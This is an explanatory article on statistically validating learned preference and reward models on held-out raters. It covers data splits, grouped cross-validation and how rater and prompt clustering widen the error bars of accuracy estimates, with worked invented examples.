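# Validating learned preference models on held-out raters, and the effect of rater clustering

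## Preference data, reward models and the meaning of "held out"

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will choose. In AI development the usual kind is the reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, or use the scores to pick the best of several. Every preference model learns from the judgments of raters, who are people (or sometimes AI systems). There are often few raters, but the finished system has to suit many people who never rated anything. For example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and judge responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

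A held-out rater is someone with no judgments in the data used to fit the shared part of the model. Testing on held-out raters directly checks whether a preference model works beyond its own raters. Rater clustering, the tendency of one person's judgments to resemble each other, complicates the test. A model can learn its raters' habits and so predict them better than it predicts other people. A validation score can also be much less certain than the number of judgments suggests, because 1,000 judgments from 20 people usually provide less information about people in general than 1,000 judgments from 1,000 people.

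### Fitting a reward model

A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one; that is a comparison. Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. Each option has a score r, and the probability that a rater chooses A over B is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

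Equal scores give a 50% probability that the rater picks A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The score difference is the log odds of that choice. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

A sports league has few teams and many matches, but in preference data for language models, a given response is typically compared with only one other response, once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response. This also lets it score text that no rater has seen. Fitting the model means adjusting the network's parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

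Sun and colleagues' derivation of the formula assumes that every response has one true utility, which each rater perceives with some bias. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses is drawn independently from a logistic distribution at every comparison. A rater who always favours the longer answer violates the second assumption, because her bias repeats from one comparison to the next. An ordinary reward model cannot represent such a habit. It learns something like the average opinion, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population average.

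### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Log loss also takes the model's confidence into account. It is the average of −ln(p) over the test comparisons, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose a test set has four comparisons, and the model gave the chosen responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four are above 0.5, so accuracy is 75%. The log losses are 0.11, 0.36, 0.51 and 1.61, with a mean of 0.65, slightly better than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%. A second model with more extreme probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 also has an accuracy of 75%, but its mean log loss is 1.16, much worse than always predicting 50%. Studies of reward models mostly report accuracy. Information criteria, which analysts sometimes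 use in place of a held-out test, use the log loss scale.

Accuracy also depends on how one averages over raters. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) define accuracy over each user's own test comparisons in *LoRe*, a method for personalised reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) pools all test comparisons in one average, which gives more weight to raters with more comparisons. If a model gets 80% of one rater's 90 comparisons right and 40% of another rater's 10, the pooled accuracy is 76%, while the mean of the two raters' accuracies is 60%.

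### Why the rows are not independent

A preference dataset has one row per comparison. A few invented rows are enough to show the trouble:

| Rater | Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1 | A | B | A |
| Ana | P1 | B | C | B |
| Ana | P1 | A | C | A |
| Ana | P2 | D | E | E |
| Ben | P1 | A | B | B |

Ana supplies four of the five rows, so most of the table reflects her tastes. Prompt P1 also appears in four rows, and if it is odd or ambiguous, that affects all four.

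Real datasets have the same structure on a larger scale. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to train reward models, contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 distinct prompts. Each pair has four annotations from a pool of 227 annotators. On average, there are about two pairs per prompt and 184 judgments per annotator. In the Reddit TLDR data, where workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers with an average of 4,000 labelled pairs each.

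Rows that come from the same ranking are even more closely related. Asking a rater to rank K responses saves time, since a ranking yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but these pairs are not independent. Ana's three rows on P1 may come from one ranking, A above B above C, in which case the first two rows imply the third. In a ranking of nine responses, the 8 pairs of adjacent responses determine the other 28. If a random split puts "A over B" and "B over C" in the training set and "A over C" in the test set, a model that has memorised the training rows will get the test row right without having learned anything that applies to other prompts. The InstructGPT developers found that shuffled pairs made their reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so they put all pairs from a prompt in one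 training batch.

Rater identifiers are easy to leave out of a preference dataset because an ordinary reward model doesn't use them. Barreto and colleagues list them as a small extra requirement of their own method. Without these identifiers, nobody can hold out whole raters or check how strongly judgments cluster by rater.

### What a validation score may stand for

"Accuracy on held-out data" can refer to at least three prediction tasks.

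One task is to predict a new comparison by a known rater, whose other judgments helped to fit the model. Barreto and colleagues call success at this intra-user generalisation. A second task is to predict any comparison by a new rater, about whom the model has no information. Barreto and colleagues use inter-user generalisation for prediction across the whole population, including people who gave no training data. Statisticians make a similar distinction when they work with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each individual a personal deviation from the average. *NoLimits.jl*, a software package for such models (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2026), offers cross-validation at the level of observations for predicting more data from known individuals, and at the level of subjects for predicting data from new ones. The software can use an estimate of a known individual's deviation,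 but for a new individual it has only the distribution of deviations in the population.

The remaining, intermediate task is to predict a new rater's comparison after seeing a few of that rater's judgments. Personalised reward models depend on these judgments, which are called adaptation examples. LoRe, for instance, learns a set of shared scoring functions from one group of users. For a new user, it keeps those functions fixed and estimates only how much weight that person puts on each.

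The way in which researchers divide the data decides which of these tasks the score measures.

| What goes into the test set | Raters | Prompts | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | known | often known | another choice by a known rater, often on a familiar prompt |
| Whole prompts | known | new | a choice by a known rater on a new prompt |
| Whole raters | new | known, if raters share prompts | a choice by a new rater |
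| Whole raters and whole prompts | new | new | a choice by a new rater on a new prompt |
| Whole raters, except a few adaptation examples each | new, slightly known | depends on the design | a choice by a new rater after adaptation |

The MultiPref experiments in *ResponseRank* are close to the top row of the table. After filtering, *ResponseRank* shuffled 9,846 comparisons and split off 2,000 as a test set. With two pairs per prompt and well over a hundred judgments per annotator, many prompts and most annotators will appear on both sides of the split. This is fine for comparing training methods on the same pool of people, but the resulting accuracy is no evidence of how well the models predict other people's preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) is stricter about prompts. It uses Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations in which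 users label the responses they receive, and holds out whole conversation turns so that pairs from one turn cannot appear on both sides, although the users are still the same.

Holding out whole raters and whole prompts together requires discarding data. Suppose every rater has judged every prompt, and a researcher reserves 20% of the raters and 20% of the prompts. The test set is the 4% of rows where both are reserved, and the training set is the 64% where neither is. The researcher must discard the remaining 32%, because each of those rows shares either its rater or its prompt with the training set. Some datasets avoid this problem by design. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how, in Community Alignment and in PRISM, a similar collection of conversations, the user who writes the prompt also labels the responses. Holding out a user therefore holds out that user's prompts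 too, except in the rare case where two users write the same prompt.

Bose and colleagues divide the data for the adaptation task into four sets: training data from "seen" users, test data from the same users, a few examples from "unseen" users, and test data from those unseen users. On Reddit TLDR they had 20 seen and 20 unseen workers. They fitted the shared part of the model to 100 or 150 pairs from each seen worker and used 50 pairs from each unseen worker for adaptation. "Unseen accuracy" in such a study is therefore accuracy on new raters after adaptation, not accuracy on raters the model has no data from. Their "overall" accuracy is midway between the seen and unseen figures, so it corresponds to neither task. *PerSPL* (2026), which calls the adaptation examples a support set, reports seen and unseen users separately.

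The word "user" can be misleading in descriptions of data splits. The InstructGPT developers split their prompts by user ID, so the validation and test sets contained no data from users in the training set. Those users were the customers who wrote the prompts. Other people, the labelers, judged the responses, and splitting by customer does not hold out labelers.

### Grouped cross-validation, step by step

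A single group of held-out raters may be unusually easy or hard to predict, and with 20 or 40 raters in all, setting many of them aside is expensive. Grouped k-fold cross-validation lets every rater serve for testing once. The procedure is easiest to follow on a small dataset, here an invented one that also serves as the running example: 20 raters judge 50 comparisons each, 1,000 rows in total. With k = 5:

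1. List the raters and deal them at random into five folds of four. All 50 rows of a rater go wherever the rater goes.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model from scratch to the other 16 raters, 800 rows. If the learning rate or any other setting needs tuning, tune it on these 16 raters only.
3. Predict the 200 comparisons in the fold set aside, and record for each whether the prediction was right and what its log loss was.
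4. Repeat with each of the other folds, so that all 1,000 rows end up with a prediction from a model that never saw the rater.
5. Average the results, and keep the rater's name next to each one, because the error bar will depend on it.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation splits the data by row instead of by rater. In the same dataset, each test fold would then hold about 10 of a rater's judgments while the other 40 or so were in the training data, so the result would measure performance on raters the model had already seen. The widely used Python library scikit-learn automates the grouped version with *GroupKFold*, which places each group in the test set exactly once, requires at least as many groups as folds, and aims for roughly equal numbers of rows per fold. Any label can define the groups, so the same routine can also hold out whole prompts.

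With one rater per fold, the method becomes leave-one-rater-out. The running example would need 20 fits, each to 950 rows, which is trivial for a small regression but takes a lot of compute for a large neural network. Using fewer folds takes less compute, but each model is then trained on fewer raters than the final one will be (16 instead of 20 with five folds), which tends to make the estimate slightly pessimistic.

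### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Grouped cross-validation tests a model on raters who weren't in its training data, but it doesn't make judgments from the same rater independent. The standard measures of that dependence come from survey sampling and medical trials, where patients cluster by doctor or clinic.

To apply them to accuracy, write 1 for each comparison that the model predicts correctly and 0 for each that it gets wrong. Part of the variance in these ones and zeros lies between raters, because some people are easier to predict than others, and the rest lies within raters. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share between raters:

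ρ = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + within-rater variance)

In the simple model where each judgment is an overall mean plus a rater effect plus independent noise, ρ is also the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. Its value depends on the quantity being averaged, so the same 20 people can have one ρ for "the model predicted this choice correctly" and a quite different one for "the rater chose the longer response".

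The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Take n judgments by one rater, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum has n terms of σ², one for each judgment, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different judgments. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the rater's mean:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Independent judgments would give a variance of σ²/n, so the design effect is 1 + (n−1)ρ. The design effect is the same for an average over several raters with n judgments each. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision, equals the total number of judgments divided by the design effect.

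Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain the idea with a trial in which 4 physicians recruit 32 patients each. With ρ at only 0.017, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.017 = 1.527, and the 128 patients count as 84. Spread over 16 physicians with 8 patients each, the same 128 would count as 114. If ρ were 1, every patient of a physician would give the same answer, and the effective sample size would fall to the number of physicians. (The article prints the design effect for that case as 1, evidently a slip: the formula gives n.)

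Even a small correlation can therefore greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large, as clusters of preference judgments often are. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a note in the BMJ, gives an example with 50 patients per practice and ρ = 0.019. The design effect is 1.93, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

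In the running example, each rater has 50 judgments. Suppose the model predicts 700 of the 1,000 choices correctly, an accuracy of 70%, and ρ for correctness is 0.05. Both figures are invented, like the raters, and the calculation leaves out dependence through shared prompts for now. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.45, or about 290 judgments. Even a correlation this small means that accuracy differs noticeably between raters. If correct predictions are scored 1 and incorrect ones 0, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between raters is 5% of that, or 0.0105, and its square root is about 0.10. The model's underlying accuracy therefore varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so 60% for one rater and 80% for another would not be unusual.

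## How rater clustering widens the error bars of a validation score

The 1,000 judgments in the running example give about as much precision as 290 independent ones, so an error bar that treats all 1,000 as independent is too narrow. The right width depends on how much of the variance lies between raters rather than within them. The calculation is simplest for a fixed model, meaning one trained on other people's judgments and only tested on these 20 raters. Cross-validation, in which the same raters' judgments are used for training in some rounds and testing in others, needs further adjustments.

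### The variance of mean accuracy

Each rater has an underlying accuracy, the share of her choices that the model would predict correctly if she kept judging indefinitely. Let B be the variance of underlying accuracy between raters. Each rater's individual judgments, scored 1 or 0 as before, also vary around her underlying accuracy. Let W be this within-rater variance, averaged over all raters.

When a rater gives n judgments, much of the variation within her judgments averages out, and only W/n of it remains in her observed accuracy. B does not shrink, because all n judgments share the same underlying accuracy. The mean over m independent raters therefore has the variance

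(B + W/n) / m

This is the design effect formula in another form, since B is ρ times the total variance and W is the rest.

In the running example, the total variance is 0.21 and ρ is 0.05, so B is 0.0105 and W is 0.1995. With 20 raters and 50 judgments each, the variance of the mean is (0.0105 + 0.0040) / 20, or about 0.00072. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.7 percentage points. An analyst who treats the rows as independent would compute a standard error of √(0.21 / 1,000), or 1.4 points.

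Clustering widens the 95% interval a little more than it widens the standard error. The naive interval, which assumes a large independent sample, extends 1.96 standard errors either side, here 2.8 points. But the variation between raters is estimated from only 20 people. The usual way to allow for this is to use a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of raters), which replaces 1.96 with 2.09. With the larger standard error as well, the interval extends 5.6 points either side. An accuracy of 70% is then compatible with about 64% to 76% in the wider population, compared with 67% to 73% for the naive interval.

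The formula also shows what more data would buy.

| Raters | Judgments each | Total judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same 20 people reduces the standard error by less than half a point, and the error cannot fall below √(B/20), which is 2.3 points, however many judgments they make. Spreading the original 1,000 judgments over 100 people reduces it far more. At 50 judgments per person, a researcher would need 69 raters and 3,450 judgments to reach the 1.4 points given by the naive calculation.

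For a fixed number of judgments, collecting one per rater gives the most precise score, but recruiting and instructing raters also costs money. If each new rater costs as much as c judgments, the variance for a given budget is smallest at √(c × W/B) judgments per rater. W/B is 19 in the example, so if a new rater costs as much as 20 judgments, the best number is about 19 judgments per rater. If ρ were larger, it would be better to have more raters make fewer judgments each.

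### A bound from learning theory

The interval of 5.6 points relies on the mean being roughly normally distributed. Barreto and colleagues arrive at the same two variances without that assumption. Their Proposition 1 concerns the gap between a model's measured loss on m raters with n judgments each and its true loss in the population the raters come from. For any one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

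(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(B + W/n))], where g = ln(2/δ)

B and W are now variances of the loss, and the loss must lie between 0 and 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale it. For accuracy, one can use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. It has the same variances as accuracy, so the figures from the running example still apply.

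The proof starts by averaging each rater's n losses. Judgments by the same rater depend on each other, but the m averages are independent because Barreto and colleagues assume that each rater is a separate random draw from the population. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then implies that the overall mean differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−mε² / (2V + 2ε/3)). V is the variance of one rater's average, which equals B + W/n, as explained above. Setting this upper limit equal to δ and solving the resulting quadratic equation for ε gives the bound.

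For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is ln 40, or 3.69. With 20 raters and 50 judgments each, the bound is 15.7 percentage points. With 1,000 raters and one judgment each, it is 4.1 points. Unlimited judgments from the 20 raters would lower the first bound only to 14.9 points.

The bound for 20 raters is almost three times as wide as the t interval because it must hold for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1, including one in which a rare kind of rater has a very high loss and is missing from the sample. That possibility matters much less with 1,000 raters, where the bound is already close to its large-sample limit of 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the normal interval. Researchers would normally use the t interval to report results. The proposition is more useful for planning data collection. Barreto and colleagues conclude from it that, for a fixed number of judgments,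 the bound is smallest with one judgment from each rater, which agrees with the table above. They add that this may not always be feasible.

### Choosing the model on the same raters

Proposition 1 covers a model chosen without using the test raters' ratings. But developers often score many versions on those same raters and keep the best one, whose score then reflects both its quality and luck.

Suppose 100 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70%, each measured with a standard error of 2.7 points. If their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would average nearly 77%, about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller but not zero.

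A bound can account for the search by holding for all N candidate models at once. If it fails for each model with probability at most δ/N, it fails for at least one of them with probability at most δ. In the formula, g becomes ln(2N/δ), so the bound grows slowly with N when there are many raters. For 100 models with the variances of the running example, the bound for 1,000 raters grows from 4.1 to 6.2 points. The bound for 20 raters grows from 15.7 to 31.5 points, which makes it nearly useless.

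Training is also a search, over infinitely many settings of the model's parameters. In Proposition 2, Barreto and colleagues therefore replace N with a covering number, the smallest number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a loss of α. The proposition limits how much worse the model with the lowest training loss can be than the best model in the class. But the covering number can be huge. Their general upper limit for it has an exponent that multiplies the number of users by the number of possible prompts and by the square of the number of possible responses.

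Their Proposition 4 avoids covering numbers by considering only logistic regression on fixed numerical representations of the user, the prompt and the responses. One term in its bound, 3√(ln(6/δ) / 2m), depends on the number of raters, m, but not on the number of judgments. With 20 raters and δ at 0.05, this term is 1.04, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 1,000 raters it is 0.15. Such results explain why the number of raters matters for training as well as testing, but they cannot provide error bars for a reward model. The practical remedy is to choose the model on one group of raters and measure its accuracy on another.

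### Estimating the standard error from the data

B and W are known in an invented example, but in practice a researcher has to estimate the standard error from the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a tool from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to tests of language models. His clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. With raters as the clusters, the calculation runs as follows:

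1. Subtract the overall accuracy from each row's score of 1 or 0.
2. Add up the resulting differences for each rater.
3. Square each rater's total and add up the squares.
4. Divide by the square of the number of rows, and take the square root.

Squaring a rater's total multiplies each of her differences by every other one. If her judgments are unrelated, these products cancel on average and the result is close to the naive standard error. If the model tends to be right on most of her choices or wrong on most of them, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The method does not require an estimate of ρ or equal numbers of judgments per rater.

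If four raters each make ten judgments and the model correctly predicts 9, 8, 6 and 5 of them, its overall accuracy is 28 out of 40, or 70%, an average of 7 correct per rater. The four raters' counts differ from that average by +2, +1, −1 and −2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. The clustered standard error is therefore √(10 / 40²), or 7.9 percentage points, compared with a naive standard error of 7.2 points.

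Miller found larger differences on real benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 text passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions. These ratios come from dependence between questions, so they don't indicate how strongly judgments by one rater depend on each other. But the size of the correction can vary widely even among tests of a similar kind. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. In the running example, that would mean reporting an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 2.7 points, from 1,000 judgments by 20 raters.

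The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole raters, gives almost the same standard error by simulation. A computer draws 20 raters with replacement from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a rater is drawn, all 50 of their judgments are included. The computer calculates the accuracy on this new dataset and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these accuracies is the standard error. Resampling individual judgments instead would break up each rater's judgments and give the naive standard error of 1.4 points.

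Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The clustered formula is enough for mean accuracy, but the bootstrap also works for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two models' error rates. If the analyst refits the model on each resampled dataset and cross-validates it, all copies of a rater must go into the same fold. Otherwise the model is trained and tested on copies of the same rater.

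### Corrections for few raters

Both methods give standard errors that are too small when there are few raters, because they measure how far the raters lie from the sample's own mean, which is pulled towards those raters. With m raters and equal numbers of judgments, the estimated variance is on average (m − 1)/m of the true variance. In the four-rater example, where the accuracies are 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, multiplying the variance by 4/3 raises the standard error from 7.9 to 9.1 points. When all raters give the same number of judgments, the corrected clustered standard error equals the sample standard deviation of their accuracies divided by the square root of the number of raters.

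A second correction is to take the multiplier from the t distribution. Miller's intervals use 1.96 throughout, which makes little difference with the hundreds of clusters in his benchmarks. With four raters, the t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 3.18, so the 95% interval extends 29 points either side rather than 15.

If the raters' accuracies are roughly normally distributed and everyone gives equally many judgments, a nominal 95% interval computed without either correction contains the true value about 93% of the time with 20 raters and about 85% of the time with five. Coverage is worse when raters give unequal numbers of judgments. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and warn that with panels of 11 to 20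 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Statistical software offers further corrections for uneven data. Bias-reduced estimators (often called CR2) enlarge the differences of influential clusters before squaring them, and a matching adjustment lowers the degrees of freedom when a few clusters dominate. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every rater in the dataset and randomly flips the sign of each rater's differences to estimate how large a result could arise by chance. None of these methods makes up for having very few raters. With four raters, there are only 16 possible sign patterns, so a two-sided bootstrap test cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125.

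### Raters who judge the same prompts

So far, judgments have been linked only by a shared rater. When raters also judge the same prompts, a difficult prompt lowers the model's accuracy for everyone who judges it. Statisticians call such raters and prompts "crossed", since neither is contained in the other.

Suppose all 20 raters judge the same 50 prompts once each, 5% of the variance still lies between raters, and another 10% lies between prompts. The prompt share is also invented. If B stands for the rater variance, P for the prompt variance and E for what is left, the variance of mean accuracy is

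B/20 + P/50 + E/1,000

With B at 0.0105, P at 0.021 and E at 0.1785, the standard error is 3.4 points. Clustering by rater alone would give about 2.7, because all raters saw the same prompts, and a lucky choice of prompts raises all their accuracies together without creating differences between raters. If each rater had received 50 different prompts, the standard error would be 2.7. Sharing prompts therefore makes the test less precise for the same number of judgments.

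One way to allow for both kinds of dependence is a regression with crossed random effects, which estimates a deviation for each rater and each prompt, along with the variances of both. It works well when each rater sees only some of the prompts. Another is two-way clustering, which calculates the variance once with raters as clusters and once with prompts as clusters, adds the two, and subtracts the naive variance because the sum counts it twice. In this example, two-way clustering gives 3.3 points, close to the correct 3.4.

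Two-way resampling draws raters and prompts separately, with replacement. Each row's weight is the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. The product of two random counts has about three times the variance of one count, so this method counts the leftover noise E about three times and overstates the standard error, giving almost 4 points here. The excess is small when rater and prompt effects account for most of the variance.

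The error bar should include the prompt term if the accuracy is meant to hold for new prompts as well as new people. Clustering by rater is enough if a product will always use the same prompts. It is also enough in a dataset such as PRISM, where people write their own prompts, because each prompt belongs to a single rater.

### Comparing two models on the same raters

Developers usually want to know which of two models is better, and testing both on the same raters often measures the difference more precisely than either accuracy. Suppose a second model correctly predicts 67% of the same 1,000 choices, also with a standard error of 2.7 points. If each model had been tested on a separate group of 20 raters, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be √(2.7² + 2.7²), or 3.8 points. When the models share raters, those who are hard to predict tend to lower both scores, so their effect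 largely cancels in the difference.

Miller gives a paired version of the clustered standard error for comparing two models. For each row, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's, which yields 1, 0 or −1, and applies the clustered formula to these differences. The more strongly the two models' accuracies correlate across raters, the smaller the standard error of the difference. At a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 1.7 points, and the 95% interval extends 3.6 points either side of the 3-point difference, so chance could still explain the difference. At 0.9 the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval extends 2.5 points either side, which excludes zero.

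Clustering still matters when the models' scores are paired. If one model has learned to favour long answers, it may do better than the other on raters who like long answers and worse on everyone else. The difference between their scores then varies from rater to rater, and clustering the differences by rater accounts for this variation in the standard error.

Miller's article also gives a formula for the sample size a comparison needs, with a version for clustered data. When the clusters are raters, the number needed is (1.96 + 0.84)² times the variance of the difference between the two models' accuracies on one rater's judgments, divided by the square of the true difference to be detected. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.8, detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about 50 raters.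 With 20 raters, the comparison would miss that difference more often than not.

### Weighting judgments equally or raters equally

When everyone gives the same number of judgments, pooling all rows and averaging the raters' accuracies give the same result. Real datasets are rarely this balanced. If 5 of the 20 raters gave 170 judgments each and the other 15 gave 10 each, the total would still be 1,000. With the same B and W as before, the pooled accuracy would have a standard error of 4.2 points, and the average over raters would have one of 3.6. The pooled figure is less precise because five people supply 85% of the rows. Differences between raters add about as much error to it as they would to an equally weighted average over seven people.

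Weighting raters equally can be less precise than pooling their judgments. If ρ were zero, the standard error would be 1.4 points for pooling and 2.8 for the average over raters, because the average gives a lot of weight to accuracies based on ten judgments. The most precise weights are proportional to 1/(B + W/n) for a rater with n judgments. They fall between equal weight per rater and equal weight per judgment, and a mixed-effects regression uses similar weights automatically.

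Precision alone should not decide between pooling judgments and weighting raters equally, because the two averages can estimate different things. People who give many judgments may be more practised or more consistent, and so easier to predict. Pooling then estimates accuracy on a typical judgment, while equal weighting estimates accuracy for a typical person. If a company wants to know how well a model will serve its users, and each user counts once, equal weighting is better. If heavy users matter more, and the raters' activity resembles that of the users, pooling may be better. Analysts should choose before seeing the results, because computing both averages and reporting the higher one is another selection on the test data.

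### Why folds and random seeds give the wrong error bar

Papers often report an accuracy "plus or minus" the standard deviation over several random seeds. Retraining with a new seed changes the order of the data and the initial values of some parameters, but the raters remain the same, so this standard deviation measures only how stable the training is. It could be 0.2 points while the standard error for new raters is 2.7 points.

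The spread of accuracies across cross-validation folds depends on how the researcher forms the folds. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the running example, each fold contains about ten judgments from every rater. A rater whose judgments are easy to predict therefore raises all five accuracies by about the same amount, which barely changes the spread. Dividing the standard deviation of the five accuracies by √5 gives a standard error of about 1.4 points on average, the same as the naive calculation. In grouped cross-validation, each fold contains four different raters, so the same calculation includes differences between raters and gives about 2.7 points. However, five accuracies provide only 4 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends about 7.5 points either side. It is better to calculate the standard error from the 20 raters' individual accuracies.

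Even those 20 accuracies are not independent after cross-validation, because each rater also helps to train the models that other raters test. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the variance of a cross-validated average in terms of three quantities: the variance of a single error, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance of two errors in different folds. Their data points are independent, but a rater's mean accuracy can take the place of a data point if the raters are independent of one another. In the running example, each rater shares a fold with 3 others and is separated from the remaining 16, so the variance of the overall accuracy is

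(a₁ + 3a₂ + 16a₃) / 20

Here a₁ is B + W/n, or 0.0145, and a₂ and a₃ are the covariances within and between folds. Ignoring the shared training data amounts to setting both covariances to zero. If both were only 0.0005 (a correlation of about 0.03), the standard error would rise from 2.7 to 3.5 points.

The covariances are very hard to estimate because a single run of cross-validation gives only one average. If shared training data push all the errors up or down together, this does not increase their spread. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of this average is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data.

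In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 1,000 features to 90 data points, using ten-fold cross-validation. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. This is an extreme case, with far more features than data points, but a preference model trained on 16 people also has a small sample, at least of people.

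O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, find that refitting can increase or decrease the variance, so an interval that ignores it may be too narrow or too wide. In their simulation of a smoothing method scored by squared error on predicted probabilities, refitting accounted for 45% of the leading term of the variance.

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds does not help. O'Connell and Speiser split the variance into sampling variance, which comes from the data that happened to be collected, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. With R repetitions the total is

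sampling variance + split noise / R

The differences between repetitions reflect only the split noise. Averaging over 100 random splits of the same 20 raters would give a very stable score but hardly reduce its uncertainty for new raters. Leave-one-out cross-validation has no split noise, and O'Connell and Speiser show that under typical conditions it has the lowest variance of any number of folds, despite its reputation for high variance. The theory assumes independent observations, so it should carry over to leave-one-rater-out if raters are independent and give equally many judgments, but not if they share prompts.

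A cross-validated accuracy can reflect the average performance of models fitted by the same procedure to many datasets, rather than the performance of the model in hand. For linear regression by least squares with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validated error is independent of the fitted model's true error, given the features in the data. In that setting, a researcher would learn just as much about her model's true error from cross-validating a second dataset with the same features and new outcomes.

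The proof does not cover neural networks, but the distinction matters for reward models too. A grouped cross-validation accuracy of 70% describes the procedure of recruiting 16 people and training a model on their choices. The particular network a developer releases may be somewhat better or worse. The cleanest way to find out is to test that network on people who had no part in its training or selection. The model is then fixed, as assumed at the start, so the simple formula is valid again.

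When no such people are available, Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which runs further rounds of cross-validation inside the training data to estimate how far off the estimates typically are. In their experiments, its intervals came close to the intended coverage. With rater data, the inner rounds would also have to keep each person's judgments together. The method requires many more model fits, which is practical for a small regression but rarely for a large reward model.

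### Whether to cluster at all

All these corrections assume that the raters are a sample from some larger group. In *When should you adjust standard errors for clustering?* (2022), Abadie and colleagues object to the common habit of adjusting whenever observations in a group resemble each other. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the argument, the decision should depend on how the researcher sampled the data and assigned any treatments, and correlation within clusters is not a sufficient reason to adjust.

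If the only question is how well a model predicts these 20 raters, the differences between them are not a source of error. The B/m term then drops out of the variance formula, and the standard error is √(W / 1,000), or 1.4 points. If the population is a team of 40 contractors and a random 20 of them served as test raters, half of the B/m term remains and the standard error is 2.1 points. The full 2.7 points applies only when the population is much larger than the sample. Miller makes this kind of assumption explicit for questions, which he treats as draws from an infinite "super-population".

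How researchers assign treatments can make clustered standard errors necessary even when they aren't generalizing to a larger population. Suppose they randomly give half of 20 raters one set of instructions and the other half another, to test which set makes choices easier to predict. One group's choices may be easier to predict simply because it contains, by chance, more predictable people. The standard errors for the comparison therefore need to treat the rater as the unit, even if these 20 are the only raters of interest.

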